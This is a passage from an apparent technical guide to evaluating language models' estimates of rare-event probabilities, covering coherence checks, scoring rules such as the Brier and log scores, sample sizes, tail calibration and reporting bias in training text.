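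Epstein and colleagues corrected the widths of the model's ranges using questions whose answers they knew. They measured how far each true answer fell outside the model's range, then widened every new range by the amount that would have captured the required share of those answers. This brought the 99% ranges to about 99% coverage. Since the answers were expressed as powers of ten, widening a range by 2 moved each end by a factor of 100. The correction relies on the new questions resembling the old ones, so a tester can't calibrate on common events and apply the result to rare ones. The range must also be in powers of ten or "1 in N", because "0% to 1%" includes every rate below 1 in 100.

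A probability given in words loses even more information than one given as a number. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of eleven probability expressions and compared the results with an older summary of 20 human studies. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did. But most gave "unlikely" and "improbable" higher numbers than people do, and they averaged about 51 for "possible", compared with 37 for people. A patient who reads a model's statement that side effects are "unlikely" may therefore imagine a smaller risk than the model would give as a number.

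Petridis and colleagues also tested whether models could convert a number to a word and back. They gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, then asked in a separate query what number that word meant. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original numbers by 4.5 points on average. Answering 50 every time would give an average error of 25, and four of the smaller models did worse than that. The test used only whole numbers, so it did not directly measure accuracy for events below 1%, but an error of 4.5 points would turn 1 in 10,000 into about 1 in 22.

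*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) found that models explaining a known risk in words generally chose their phrases consistently, but the phrases didn't match the risks. A tester who has to accept answers in words should define those words in the prompt, as European drug labeling defines its frequency terms.

### Checks that need no answer key

A tester can catch some of a model's errors without knowing the right answer, because if the model's answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. The simplest check is whether the probabilities that an event will and won't happen sum to one. A part also can't exceed the whole, so lightning can't kill more people in Florida than in the United States. Parts that don't overlap and leave nothing out must add up to the whole. Two wordings of the same question should also get the same answer.

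Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested whether the probability estimates of four models, including GPT-4, follow the rules of probability. They asked about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England, and combined the separate answers into sums that should equal zero, such as P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B). When people estimate the probabilities, sums with as many plus signs as minus signs come out near zero, while sums with more plus signs than minus signs come out too high. The models' answers followed the same pattern.

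Zhu and Griffiths suggest an explanation that matters a good deal for rare events. A judge may behave as if it had drawn N examples from memory and then added β imaginary cases of "yes" and β of "no". If the event's underlying probability is θ, the average answer is

(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

With β = 1, this is the small-sample formula from the survey benchmarks. If N = 10 and the event is so rare that θ is practically zero, the model's answer is 1/12, or 8.3%. Its answer for the opposite event is 11/12, so it passes the most familiar check, that the two probabilities sum to one, even though it overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of more than 80,000. If the tester divides the event into twelve parts, each part also gets about 8.3%, and the total is about 100%. Random noise in each judgment explains the 2024 data about as well, but under either explanation a tester should split a rare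 event into many parts and add up the model's answers.

*Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports a similar result for Jev, a model that outputs probabilities directly. Jev's probabilities for an event and its opposite missed the correct sum by 0.064, but those for three exclusive options overshot theirs by 0.14. The error again depended on the form of the answer. For the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, the sum for an event and its opposite was off by 0.293 when read from next-word probabilities and by 0.122 when the model stated a number.

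Making a model's probabilities consistent doesn't make them accurate. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) tried to extract better probabilities from the internal state of Gemma-2-9b, a small open-weight model. They asked it about dice rolls and trained a second network to compress its internal state into ten values. One value had to change sign when the question changed to the opposite event, and they converted that value into a probability. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should sum to 1, and on new dice questions the average gap from 1 fell from 0.14 to 0.04. However, the extracted probabilities were no more accurate than the ones the model had stated. Dividing each stated probability by the sum of the pair closed the gap at least as well, but this does little to correct estimates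 for rare events. If a model says 2% for an event and 90% for its opposite, dividing by the sum only raises the 2% to 2.2%.

Recent models seldom break the part-and-whole rule in simple cases. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never broke it in English, and Mistral Large broke it 10% of the time. Models break it more often on harder items. Jhang cites a comparison by Imannezhad and colleagues in which 18.8% of GPT-5's judgments broke the rule, compared with 58.5% of people's.

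One test applied the rule to counts of bird species. Biologists group species into genera, genera into families and families into orders, so a genus can't contain more species than its family. The tester asked six OpenAI and Anthropic models for the size of each group in separate sessions, so that models couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. Only two answers broke the rule, both from Claude Haiku 4.5. But Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini sometimes gave a genus and its family the same size. Equal sizes pass the check, but they can be correct only if the family has no other genus. The test was too small to rank the better models, but it shows why a tester should look at equal answers as well as impossible ones.

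Wording is harder to judge, because some variation is just noise. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, separated noise from lasting contradictions in seven current models. Each model estimated a probability directly and also in pieces, which the tester combined with the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(z) P(X | z)

For lightning, the pieces could be the chance of being struck and the chance of dying if struck. Potash measured the gap between the two routes in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). For small probabilities, a gap of 0.26 means that one route's estimate is about 1.3 times the other's.

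The average gap between the two routes was 0.26 for both Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3. When Potash asked questions in three wordings, GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero, so averaging would shrink them, but Gemini's largely persisted, so asking again wouldn't help. GPT-6.1 Sol had the smallest average gap, 0.08, and its 1,590 prompts cost $4 in total. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, so a large gap is a useful warning. But all of the true probabilities were between 10% and 90%, and Potash treated any answer below 1% as 1%, so the test doesn't show how well the two routes agree at one in a million.

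### The lightning question, worked through

A tester can apply these checks together to the question of how many residents of the 50 states and the District of Columbia were killed by lightning there in 2025. The true rate is about 1 in 17 or 18 million. The tester asks each question in a new conversation with web search off. Before starting, the tester decides how much disagreement to accept. This example uses a factor of 1.5 because Potash's average gaps correspond to factors of 1.1 to 1.4. All the answers in this table are invented.

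| Question | Invented answer | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One in how many residents died this way? | 1 in 15 million | Starting point | – |
| 2. What percentage died this way? | 0.0001% | Must match 1, but is 15 times higher | Fails |
| 3. What percentage did not? | 99.9999% | Must sum to 100% with 2 | Passes |
| 4. What were a resident's odds of being killed by lightning? | 1 in 1.2 million | Must match 1, but is 12.5 times higher | Fails |
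| 5. How many residents died this way? | 21 | Implies 1 in 16.3 million | Passes |
| 6. How many of them died in Florida? | 5 | Can't exceed 21 | Passes |
| 7. How many died in January? In February? (twelve questions) | 34 in total | Must match 21, but is 1.6 times higher | Fails |
| 8. What were the odds of being struck, and what share of those struck died? | 1 in 1.2 million; 10% | Implies 1 in 12 million | Passes |
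| 9. What range is 90% certain to contain the rate? | 1 in 14 million to 1 in 16 million | Should include the rates from 5 and 8 | Fails |
| 10. How likely was such a death, in words? What percentage does that mean? | "Extremely unlikely"; 1% | Must match 1, but is 150,000 times higher | Fails |

The whole set takes 23 calls, or 69 if the tester asks everything three times to see which disagreements persist.

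The failures have different likely causes. Answer 4 is close to the 1 in 1,222,000 that an old National Weather Service page gives for being struck, and it matches the model's strike odds in answer 8, so the model probably gave the odds of being struck. The monthly answers may be too high because the model gave "1" for winter months with no deaths, which the tester can see in the answers. Answers 2 and 3 agree, since 0.0001% is 1 in a million, but both are wrong.

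Three routes (1, 5 and 8) give rates between 1 in 12 million and 1 in 16.3 million, so the tester would record 1 in 15 million and discard the percentage, the narrow range and the word. This agreement doesn't prove the rate is correct. A model that based every answer on the 1984–2013 average of 51 deaths a year would give a rate of 1 in 6.7 million, which could pass all of these checks and still be too high by a factor of about 2.6.

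## Scoring reports of very small probabilities

In the lightning example, the tester got a report of 1 in 15 million, and the true rate is about 1 in 17 million. That is clearly a good answer, but a test with hundreds of questions needs a rule for scoring each report. Forecasters designed the usual rules for events like rain, and some of them barely penalize errors in probabilities near zero.

The choice of scoring rule also depends on what the tester can compare the report with. For some questions the tester knows the rate, usually from a register. For others, such as whether a particular volcano will erupt this month, the tester learns only whether the event happened.

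### What each score measures

In the formulas below, p is the reported probability, q is the true rate, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

The **Brier score** is the squared difference between the reported probability p and the outcome y, (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A report of 1% receives a penalty of 0.0001 if the event doesn't occur and 0.9801 if it does.

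The **log score** for a reported probability p is −ln(p) if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. A report of 1% scores 4.6 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. The log score has no upper limit, unlike the Brier score, which can't exceed 1.

Both are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the probability it believes. The true rate therefore scores better on average than any other report. But two proper rules can rank two wrong reports differently, and for rare events they often do.

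The **error in powers of ten** is |log<sub>10</sub>(p) − log<sub>10</sub>(q)|. A report that is wrong by a factor of ten has an error of 1, and one wrong by a factor of three has an error of about 0.5. Calculating the error requires the true rate, so a single yes-or-no outcome is not enough.

**Binned calibration error** compares groups of reports with what happened. The tester sorts N reports into bins, usually ten of equal width, and compares the average report in each bin with the share of events that occurred:

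Σ<sub>b</sub> (n<sub>b</sub> / N) × |share that occurred in bin b − average report in bin b|

Here n<sub>b</sub> is the number of reports in bin b.

The **continuous ranked probability score** (CRPS) is for quantities, such as the number of measles cases in a given week. The model supplies F(z), its probability that the number will be z or lower, and the score compares this with the actual number y:

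∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

The term 1[z ≥ y] equals 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) describes the CRPS as the Brier score added up over every possible threshold. If a model gives one number and no range, its CRPS is the distance between that number and the true value.

### Two reports, each wrong by a factor of ten

Suppose an event has a true rate of 1 in 1,000, so it should happen about 100 times in 100,000 trials. One model reports a rate of 1 in 100, and another reports 1 in 10,000.

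Under the Brier score, the high report receives a penalty of 0.9801 for each of the 100 events and 0.0001 for each of the 99,900 non-events, a total of 108.0. The true rate would have received a total of 99.9, which is 8.1 lower, or 0.000081 per trial. The low report receives a total of 99.981, only 0.081 more than the true rate, or 0.00000081 per trial.

Reporting a probability of q when the true probability is p adds (p − q)² to the expected Brier score. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) gives the example of a report that is off by 0.1, which adds 0.01.

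Under the log score, reporting the true rate gives a total loss of 790.7, compared with 1,464.5 for the high report and 931.0 for the low report. The high report therefore adds 0.0067 per trial and the low report adds 0.0014. The added loss per trial is q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), where q is the true rate and p is the reported rate.

| True rate 1 in 1,000 | Report: 1 in 100 | Report: 1 in 10,000 | Report: 0 |
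|---|---|---|---|
| Added to expected Brier score | 0.000081 | 0.00000081 | 0.000001 |
| Added to expected log score | 0.0067 | 0.0014 | Infinite |
| Error in powers of ten | 1 | 1 | Undefined |
| Binned calibration error, over many trials | 0.009 | 0.0009 | 0.001 |
| CRPS, treating the rate as the quantity | 0.009 | 0.0009 | 0.001 |

The overestimate raises the average penalty 100 times as much as the underestimate does under the Brier score, and 4.8 times as much under the log score. An overestimate slightly raises the penalty whenever the event doesn't happen, which is on almost every trial, while an underestimate raises it only when the event happens. Under the Brier score that increase is tiny, because reporting the true rate already gives a penalty of 0.998 when the event happens, and the maximum is 1. Under the log score, the underestimate raises the penalty for each event from 6.9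 to 9.2.

Ranking models by Brier score will therefore favor those that guess low, as Hobor and colleagues' models seemed to do for health conditions.

The size of a Brier score can also mislead. In this example a perfect forecaster scores 0.000999, and one who always says zero scores 0.001. Both look far better than the 0.165 achieved by the best model on news forecasts in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), but 28.5% of the events in that test happened, which makes low scores much harder to get. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) describes dividing by the score of a naive forecaster who always reports the base rate, which is a partial remedy. The report of 1 in 100 then gets 1.08, and the report of 1 in 10,000 gets 1.0008. Neither now looks like a great forecast, but the underestimate still scores almost as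 well as a perfect forecaster would.

Another problem is that a Brier or log score averaged over a ladder of rates would mostly measure performance on the most common events. Reporting 1 in 10 for a 1-in-100 event adds 0.0081 to the Brier score, while the same tenfold error on a one-in-a-million event adds about 100 million times less. Under the log score, it adds about 10,000 times less. A tester who uses either score should therefore report each level separately.

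Binned calibration error is the least suitable of these scores because reports from 0% to 10% all go into one bin, where errors can cancel. Suppose a model reports 1 in 100 for events that happen 1 time in 10,000, and 1 in 10,000 for an equal number of events that happen 1 time in 100. Every report is wrong by a factor of 100, but the average report equals the average rate, so the expected gap is zero. Bins that each cover one power of ten would expose the errors.

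When the tester knows the true rates, the error in powers of ten is the best main score. It treats the two reports in the example equally and gives a tenfold error the same weight however small the true rate is. The tester should also count how many reports were too high and how many too low, since the size of the error doesn't show its direction.

The drawback of this score is that it isn't proper. Suppose a model thinks a rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. Its probability for the event is the average of the two, about 1 in 2,000. But if the tester measures errors in powers of ten and averages their squares, the model's best report is 1 in 10,000, the midpoint on that scale. An insurer who set premiums from that report would charge about a fifth of what the model's beliefs imply. The score is suitable for testing whether a model knows a rate, but a proper score is safer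 for reports that people will use to weigh costs.

### A report of exactly zero

A model that answers in whole percentages may report 0% when its estimate is above zero but well under 1%. This barely worsens its Brier score. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) point out in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* that for any event with a true rate below one half, a report of zero gets a better expected Brier score than any report more than twice the true rate.

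Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, argues for abandoning the score because, for an event with a rate of 1 in 1,000, it ranks a forecast of zero above a forecast of 1 in 400, which Jewson calls a reasonably good attempt. Serafini and colleagues suggest that the Brier score may suit tasks where overconfidence does little harm. Jewson's objection rules it out for rare-event tests, which have to distinguish a model that assigns a rare event a small probability from one that assigns it zero.

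The log score has the opposite problem. If a model reports a probability of zero for an event that then occurs even once, the penalty is infinite, and the average stays infinite however good the other answers are. If the event does not occur during the test, the same report gets a perfect score.

The usual fix is to set a minimum probability, or floor, as Turtel and colleagues did when they raised every probability below 0.001 to 0.001. This limits the penalty for any one answer to about 6.9, which they acknowledge is too mild for overconfident low reports. Their floor may be reasonable for news forecasts, but in the example above it would change reports of 1 in 10,000, 1 in a million and zero to 1 in 1,000, the correct answer. The floor therefore has to be far below the smallest rate in the test.

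The floor also determines the penalty for reporting zero. In the example, a report of zero adds 0.013 to the expected log score with a floor of one in a billion, and 0.020 with a floor of one in a trillion. A tester who picks the floor after seeing the answers can therefore change the ranking. The error in powers of ten needs a floor too, because zero has no logarithm.

Asking for "1 in N" prevents most answers of zero. Any that remain should be counted separately, since they can matter more than the average score. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* describes a medical system that occasionally assigns a probability of zero to a tumor the patient has, and suggests that such a system probably shouldn't be in use.

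### Setting the cost of an underestimate

Overestimates and underestimates can have very different consequences. An engineer who overestimates the risk of a dam failure wastes money on inspections, while one who underestimates it may not inspect the dam at all. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, proposed a score that lets the tester set the relative cost of the two errors. They call it the shifted-power Bregman loss:

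B(q | p) = ∫<sub>q</sub><sup>p</sup> (t − q)(t + ε)<sup>−α</sup> dt

The integral adds up the penalty for moving from the true rate q to the report p. A higher α increases the penalty near zero, so it penalizes underestimates more. The small number ε keeps the penalty for reporting zero finite. Parulekar and Liu then multiply each result by q<sup>α−2</sup>, which makes the penalty for a tenfold error almost the same whether the true rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion. The score is proper, but like the error in powers of ten, it requires the true rate.

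With ε set to zero, the formula gives these relative costs for a tenfold error:

| α | Cost of underestimate : cost of overestimate | Comparable score or suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 100 | Brier score |
| 1 | 1 : 4.8 | Log score, for small probabilities |
| 1.5 | 1 : 1 | Comparing methods without favoring either error |
| 2 | 4.8 : 1 | Product safety oversight |
| 3 | 100 : 1 | Audits of catastrophic risk |

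Parulekar and Liu tested the score on methods for estimating how often very small language models produce a particular token, at probabilities from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion. At α = 1.5, a new method of theirs did best on two of the three models and tied on the third. At α = 2, an older method that tended to overestimate did better. Because the ranking depended on α, a tester should fix α in advance. They did not test the score on probabilities that a model states in an answer.

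Even a finite penalty for answering zero can be very large. Parulekar and Liu suggest setting ε to 1% of the smallest true rate divided by the largest error factor the tester expects. If the smallest true rate is 1 in 10 million and the largest expected error is a factor of 1,000, ε is one in a trillion. At α = 1.5, the penalty for answering zero for a 1-in-1,000 event would be about 21,000 times the penalty for a tenfold error. One such answer would dominate the average, so the tester still needs to count zeros separately.

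### How many trials a test needs

When the tester has only outcomes, the number of trials limits what any score can show. Suppose an event never occurs in 3,000 independent trials. If its rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of this would be 0.999<sup>3,000</sup>, or about 5%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. As a rule of thumb, if an event never occurs in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n.

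The same result is compatible with a very wide range of lower rates:

| True rate | Chance of no events in 3,000 trials |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% |
| 1 in a million | 99.7% |

Reports of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million would both be consistent with the result of such a test, although they differ by a factor of 100. Lowering the upper limit to 1 in a million would take 3 million trials without an event. The trials must also be independent, so 100 rewordings of each of 30 questions don't count as 3,000 trials.

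Choosing between two specific reports is also hard. Serafini and colleagues calculated how often 10,000 trials would distinguish a forecast of 1 in 1,000 (10 expected events) from a forecast of 1 in 3,000 (about 3). They counted one forecast as better only when a 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores excluded zero. When the true rate was 1 in 1,000, they could identify the correct forecast 21% of the time with the Brier score and 30% with the log score. When the true rate was 1 in 3,000, they could do so about 15% of the time with either score. Most of the remaining tests were inconclusive.

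Even billions of trials can be too few to estimate a very small probability precisely. The reference probabilities that Parulekar and Liu used came from about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in that many inputs, so the standard error of its estimated rate is 48% of the rate.

### More capable models and the upper tail

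Some rare events are extreme values of an ordinary quantity, such as a measles season far worse than usual. A score based only on whether the quantity passed one threshold doesn't measure how far off the forecast was. Merrill and colleagues found that scoring this way can reverse the apparent relationship between a model's general capability and its forecasting skill.

The test used weekly measles counts from U.S. states between 1928 and 1962, before there was a vaccine. It included all 1,339 state-seasons with enough data. Each of 29 language models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, received the first 12 weeks of counts from a season, with no indication of what the numbers were. It then forecast the count up to 20 weeks ahead by giving its 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles. A 90th percentile of 500 means that the model gives a 90% chance that the count will be 500 or lower.

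Merrill and colleagues compared each model's average CRPS with its position on an index of general capability. The table shows the rank correlations. A value of +1 would mean that the more capable model always forecast better, and −1 that it always forecast worse.

| Series | Correlation between capability and forecast quality |
|---|---|
| Measles, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| Measles, 16 weeks ahead | −0.42 |
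| Measles, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| COVID-19 cases | −0.54 |
| U.S. house prices from 2006, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| Prices during hyperinflation | −0.59 |
| Steady growth with a sudden drop | +0.61 |
| Recent U.S. influenza | +0.14 (not significant) |

More capable models made better short-range measles forecasts. They also made better forecasts of steady growth, even when a sudden drop followed, but worse ones when growth accelerated and then stopped abruptly. When Merrill and colleagues converted the same 16-week measles forecasts into yes-or-no forecasts and scored them with the Brier score, the more capable models did better at all nine thresholds tested, with correlations from +0.28 to +0.55.

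Their explanation is that more capable models are better at spotting accelerating growth and raise their upper percentiles to follow it, while their lower percentiles stay about the same. If growth then stops, the 90th percentile ends up far above the actual count, and the CRPS penalty grows with that distance. A yes-or-no score penalizes slightly high and absurdly high forecasts equally if they give the same probability of passing the threshold.

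At 16 weeks, however, only 21% of actual counts on average fell below the models' 90th percentiles, when 90% should have. Most of the upper percentiles were therefore too low, and those of the more capable models were closer to the right coverage. The poor average scores must have come from a minority of forecasts that were far too high. Some models had an average CRPS above 100,000 cases, while the three Mistral models averaged about 400. The models with worse average scores were prone to occasional huge errors, which matters to a hospital planner, but their typical forecasts were not necessarily worse.

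The measles result is also somewhat fragile. The 95% interval for the 16-week correlation runs from −0.70 to −0.03, and without the three Mistral models the correlation shrinks to −0.20, which could be due to chance. Adding one sentence saying that the numbers described a communicable disease changed the 20-week correlation from −0.50 to −0.08 among the 23 models in that comparison. Naming the country and start date turned the COVID-19 correlation positive. For hyperinflation, naming the country and period made no difference, although the four models questioned directly about these episodes identified the crisis 46 times out of 48. Claude Opus 4.6 was the newest model in the study, so the results may not hold for models from late 2026.

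A tester can look for this kind of failure by checking tail calibration, which is calibration for the extreme outcomes alone. Shahroudi and Kull (2026), in *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold*, divide it into two checks at a threshold t chosen in advance. One is whether outcomes pass t as often as the forecasts predicted. The other is whether the outcomes that do pass it are as extreme as predicted. For each of those outcomes, the tester calculates

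Z = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

If the forecasts are right, the values of Z are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Values bunched near 1 mean the extremes were worse than forecast. Forecasts can look well calibrated overall and still fail these checks, because the more numerous ordinary cases hide errors in the tail. But the checks have little data. For example, if 20 outcomes pass the threshold, a chart with ten bars has about two outcomes per bar.

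*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) applies these checks to weather forecasts for 2022, comparing AI weather models (which are not language models) with the main European physics-based forecast. In forecasts made three days ahead, record heat occurred 1.48 times as often as the physics-based system predicted, and 0.97 times as often as the AI model WeatherNext2 predicted. Earlier studies had found AI models worse at predicting extremes. Wessel and colleagues attribute this to the scoring. Those studies mostly tested AI models that output a single temperature, and training with squared error had taught these models to predict the average of the possible outcomes, which almost always falls short of a record.

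## Finding out whether written sources distorted the estimate

A score shows how far an estimate is above or below the true rate, but not what caused the error. One possible cause is the text the model learned from. Writers give a plane crash far more attention than a motorcycle crash, so a model could learn faithfully from what they write and still overestimate the rate of plane crashes and underestimate the rate of motorcycle crashes. If a tester can show that this is happening, the finding also helps when the true rate is unknown, because it suggests which other estimates may be too high or too low.

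### Why mentions are not events

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared almost four times as often as "breathed". "Was late" outnumbered "was on time" by 15 to 1. Phrases like "my eyes" were about 390 times as common as the same phrases with "spleen", although nearly everyone has both.

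For crashes, they also had the true numbers for the United States in 2006:

| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Airplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

There were about 1,200 motorcycle crashes for every plane crash, but the web pages mention plane crashes about twice as often as motorcycle crashes. The last column is only a rough guide, because the crash counts come from one country in one year, while the web pages discuss crashes around the world over many decades.

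Gordon and Van Durme trace the distortion to two choices that writers make. First, writers leave out what readers already know, following the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that people should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Readers know that people have two legs, so a writer mentions the number of legs when a man has only one. Second, writers leave out what they think won't interest readers. A report on a forest fire gives the number of homes destroyed but not the effect on chipmunks.

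Reporting bias can push a model's estimate for a rare event up if the event is dramatic and down if it is dull. Hardly anyone writes about a scratch on the left bicep, for example, even though it may be less common than a pregnancy. A test made up entirely of shark attacks and plane crashes would miss the underestimates.

Text can imply ordinary facts without stating them. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two, and "I hadn't slept in days" implies that they normally sleep every day. Training text also contains published statistics. A model that uses this evidence well could make better estimates than the mention counts would suggest, so bias in the text doesn't prove that the model is biased.

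### What Americans die from and what the news covers

Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) gives a more recent measure of the gap. It compares 15 causes that accounted for 76% of American deaths in 2023 with the share of articles about each in the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of these deaths and received 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism together received more than half. The figures for the New York Times show how uneven the distortion is:

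| Cause | Share of these deaths | Share of coverage | Coverage relative to deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 29% | 2.8% | About a tenth |
| Cancer | 27% | 4.1% | About a seventh |
| Accidents | 7.8% | 9.7% | 1.2 times |
| Terrorism | 0.0007% (16 deaths) | About 12% | More than 18,000 times |

Newspapers gave homicide 43 times its share of coverage. Their coverage of accidents was close to proportionate, so a tester can't assume that newspapers overreport every kind of violent or sudden death.

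According to the methodology notes in Acisu (2025), the terrorism count includes articles about terrorism in conflicts, but the 16 deaths were all in the United States. The search terms for homicide include "assault" and "shooting", so some of those articles are probably about people who survived. Neither problem comes close to explaining the whole gap. Acisu also repeated the searches on more than 200 American outlets and got similar shares, with more coverage of cancer and COVID-19 and slightly less of terrorism.

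Another of Acisu's choices suits a study of newspapers better than a study of language models. The searches count an article only if it mentions the cause of death several times, which often removes half the articles or more, including many obituaries. But an obituary that mentions cancer once is still training text, so a tester who builds mention counts for a model should count both with and without this requirement.

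News is also only part of a model's training data, and other sources have different biases. *Hollywood's misrepresentation of death* (2024) found that films strongly overrepresent suicide and, to a lesser degree, accidents. Medical papers presumably give heart disease much more space than newspapers do. The table therefore shows how large the distortion can get in one kind of text, and the distortion across a model's whole training set could be much smaller.

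### Whether models correct the bias or pass it on

The early evidence was discouraging. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) used American statistics to work out how often events such as blinking, eating, getting arrested and dying happen in a person's lifetime. They then looked at the probabilities that three early models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, gave to those verbs in unfinished sentences like "The person is ...".

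The models did better than phrase counts on some common actions that people rarely write about, including blinking and eating, but worse on others, including breathing. The models also overestimated very rare events, sometimes by more than the phrase counts did. Overall, the phrase counts matched real life more closely than any of the models did. On a measure of mismatch where zero is perfect, they scored 2.94, compared with 3.08 for RoBERTa and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2.

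The errors also resembled the training text. BERT overestimated how often people die, and Shwartz and Choi suggest that this is because it learned from Wikipedia, which has many articles about dead people. RoBERTa learned from the web and overestimated newsworthy events such as being murdered or arrested. The two models differ in other ways, but this is some evidence that training text affects which events a model overestimates.

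But the method makes a biased result likely, because even a perfect predictor of web text would rank "murdered" above "breathed". *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues that the sound way to get a probability about the world from a language model without special training is to have the model state one. The 2020 study shows that models learned the bias, but not what a model would answer if asked how many people are murdered each year.

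Later and much larger models did better when asked about the colors of objects. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) used 521 objects whose typical colors people had rated. In Google's collection of digitized books, "green banana" is more common than "yellow banana", and going by the phrase counts gives the right color for only 36.3% of the objects. RoBERTa and GPT-2 were about as accurate as the phrase counts. PaLM-540B, a much larger Google model, got 64.9% right when the prompt included five worked examples. On objects with a single typical color, the largest GPT-3 model scored 82.3%, compared with 43.9% for the phrase counts.

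Liu and colleagues also measured whether each model's color rankings were closer to people's judgments or to the phrase counts. These are the rank correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement:

| Model | People, five examples | Phrase counts, five examples | People, no examples | Phrase counts, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, smallest | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| GPT-3, largest | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
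| PaLM, smallest | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| PaLM, largest | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.66 |

With five examples in the prompt, the largest models' answers were closer to people's than to the phrase counts, and Liu and colleagues conclude that scale can overcome this kind of reporting bias. Without examples, the same models' answers were closer to the phrase counts. The models had evidently learned the typical colors, but their answers followed common phrases when the prompt didn't show what sort of answer was wanted. A tester who finds a distorted estimate should therefore try other prompts before attributing the distortion to what the model has learned.

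Color is also an unusually easy case, and *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), a study of models that learn from captioned images, leaves it out for that reason. Black shoes and a black horse are about the same color, so a model can apply what it learns about one object to another. The word "before" is harder because scenes before a game and before an exam look nothing alike, and scale didn't make up for what captions leave out about it. Rates of rare events seem closer to this harder case, since knowing how often planes crash reveals little about how often dams fail. A frequency question also requires the right power of ten, while a color question requires only the right choice among eleven options.

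*Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) found that models distinguished likely events from unlikely ones less reliably than possible events from impossible ones, a weakness that bears more directly on rare events. The study compared the probabilities that five models assigned to pairs of sentences made from the same words. When one sentence described an impossible event, such as "The laptop bought the teacher", the models assigned the possible one a higher probability 96% of the time on average. When the event was merely unlikely, such as "The boy tutored the nanny", they assigned the likely one a higher probability only 78% of the time. People's ratings favored the right sentence in 100% of the pairs with an impossible event and 95% of those with an unlikely one.

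Reporting bias is a plausible explanation. Laptops never buy anything, so almost no text describes them doing so. Boys do occasionally tutor their nannies, and people may write about it because it is odd, which would give the event more mentions than its frequency warrants. A model that has mainly learned what can happen would have trouble telling a 1 in 100 event from a 1 in a million event, because both are possible.

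These models had no post-training, and larger ones did better on the unlikely events, so current models may have narrowed the gap. But another result from Kauf and colleagues suggests that sentence probabilities are a poor way to measure it. When they replaced the words in a sentence with near-synonyms, people's ratings of the two versions correlated at 0.90, but the models' scores correlated at only 0.27 to 0.56. A difference in probability between "killed by lightning" and "electrocuted in a storm" could therefore come entirely from the wording.

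### Diseases in text, in models and in patients

In medicine, researchers can directly compare how often texts mention a disease alongside a group of people, which group a model associates with the disease, and who has it. *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) examined 89 diseases. It counted how often each one appeared within 250 tokens of words for a racial or gender group in The Pile, a public collection of training text. It also measured the probability that various models assigned to sentences such as "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America". For 15 of the diseases, official survey data gave the true rate in each group.

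Two model families, Pythia and Mamba, were trained only on The Pile, so their training text was known exactly. Their rankings of the groups had almost no correlation with the true rankings and in most cases correlated better with the mention counts, especially for gender. Models trained on other data, including Llama 3 and Mistral, matched the true rankings no better. The median correlation was −0.05 and the highest was 0.33.

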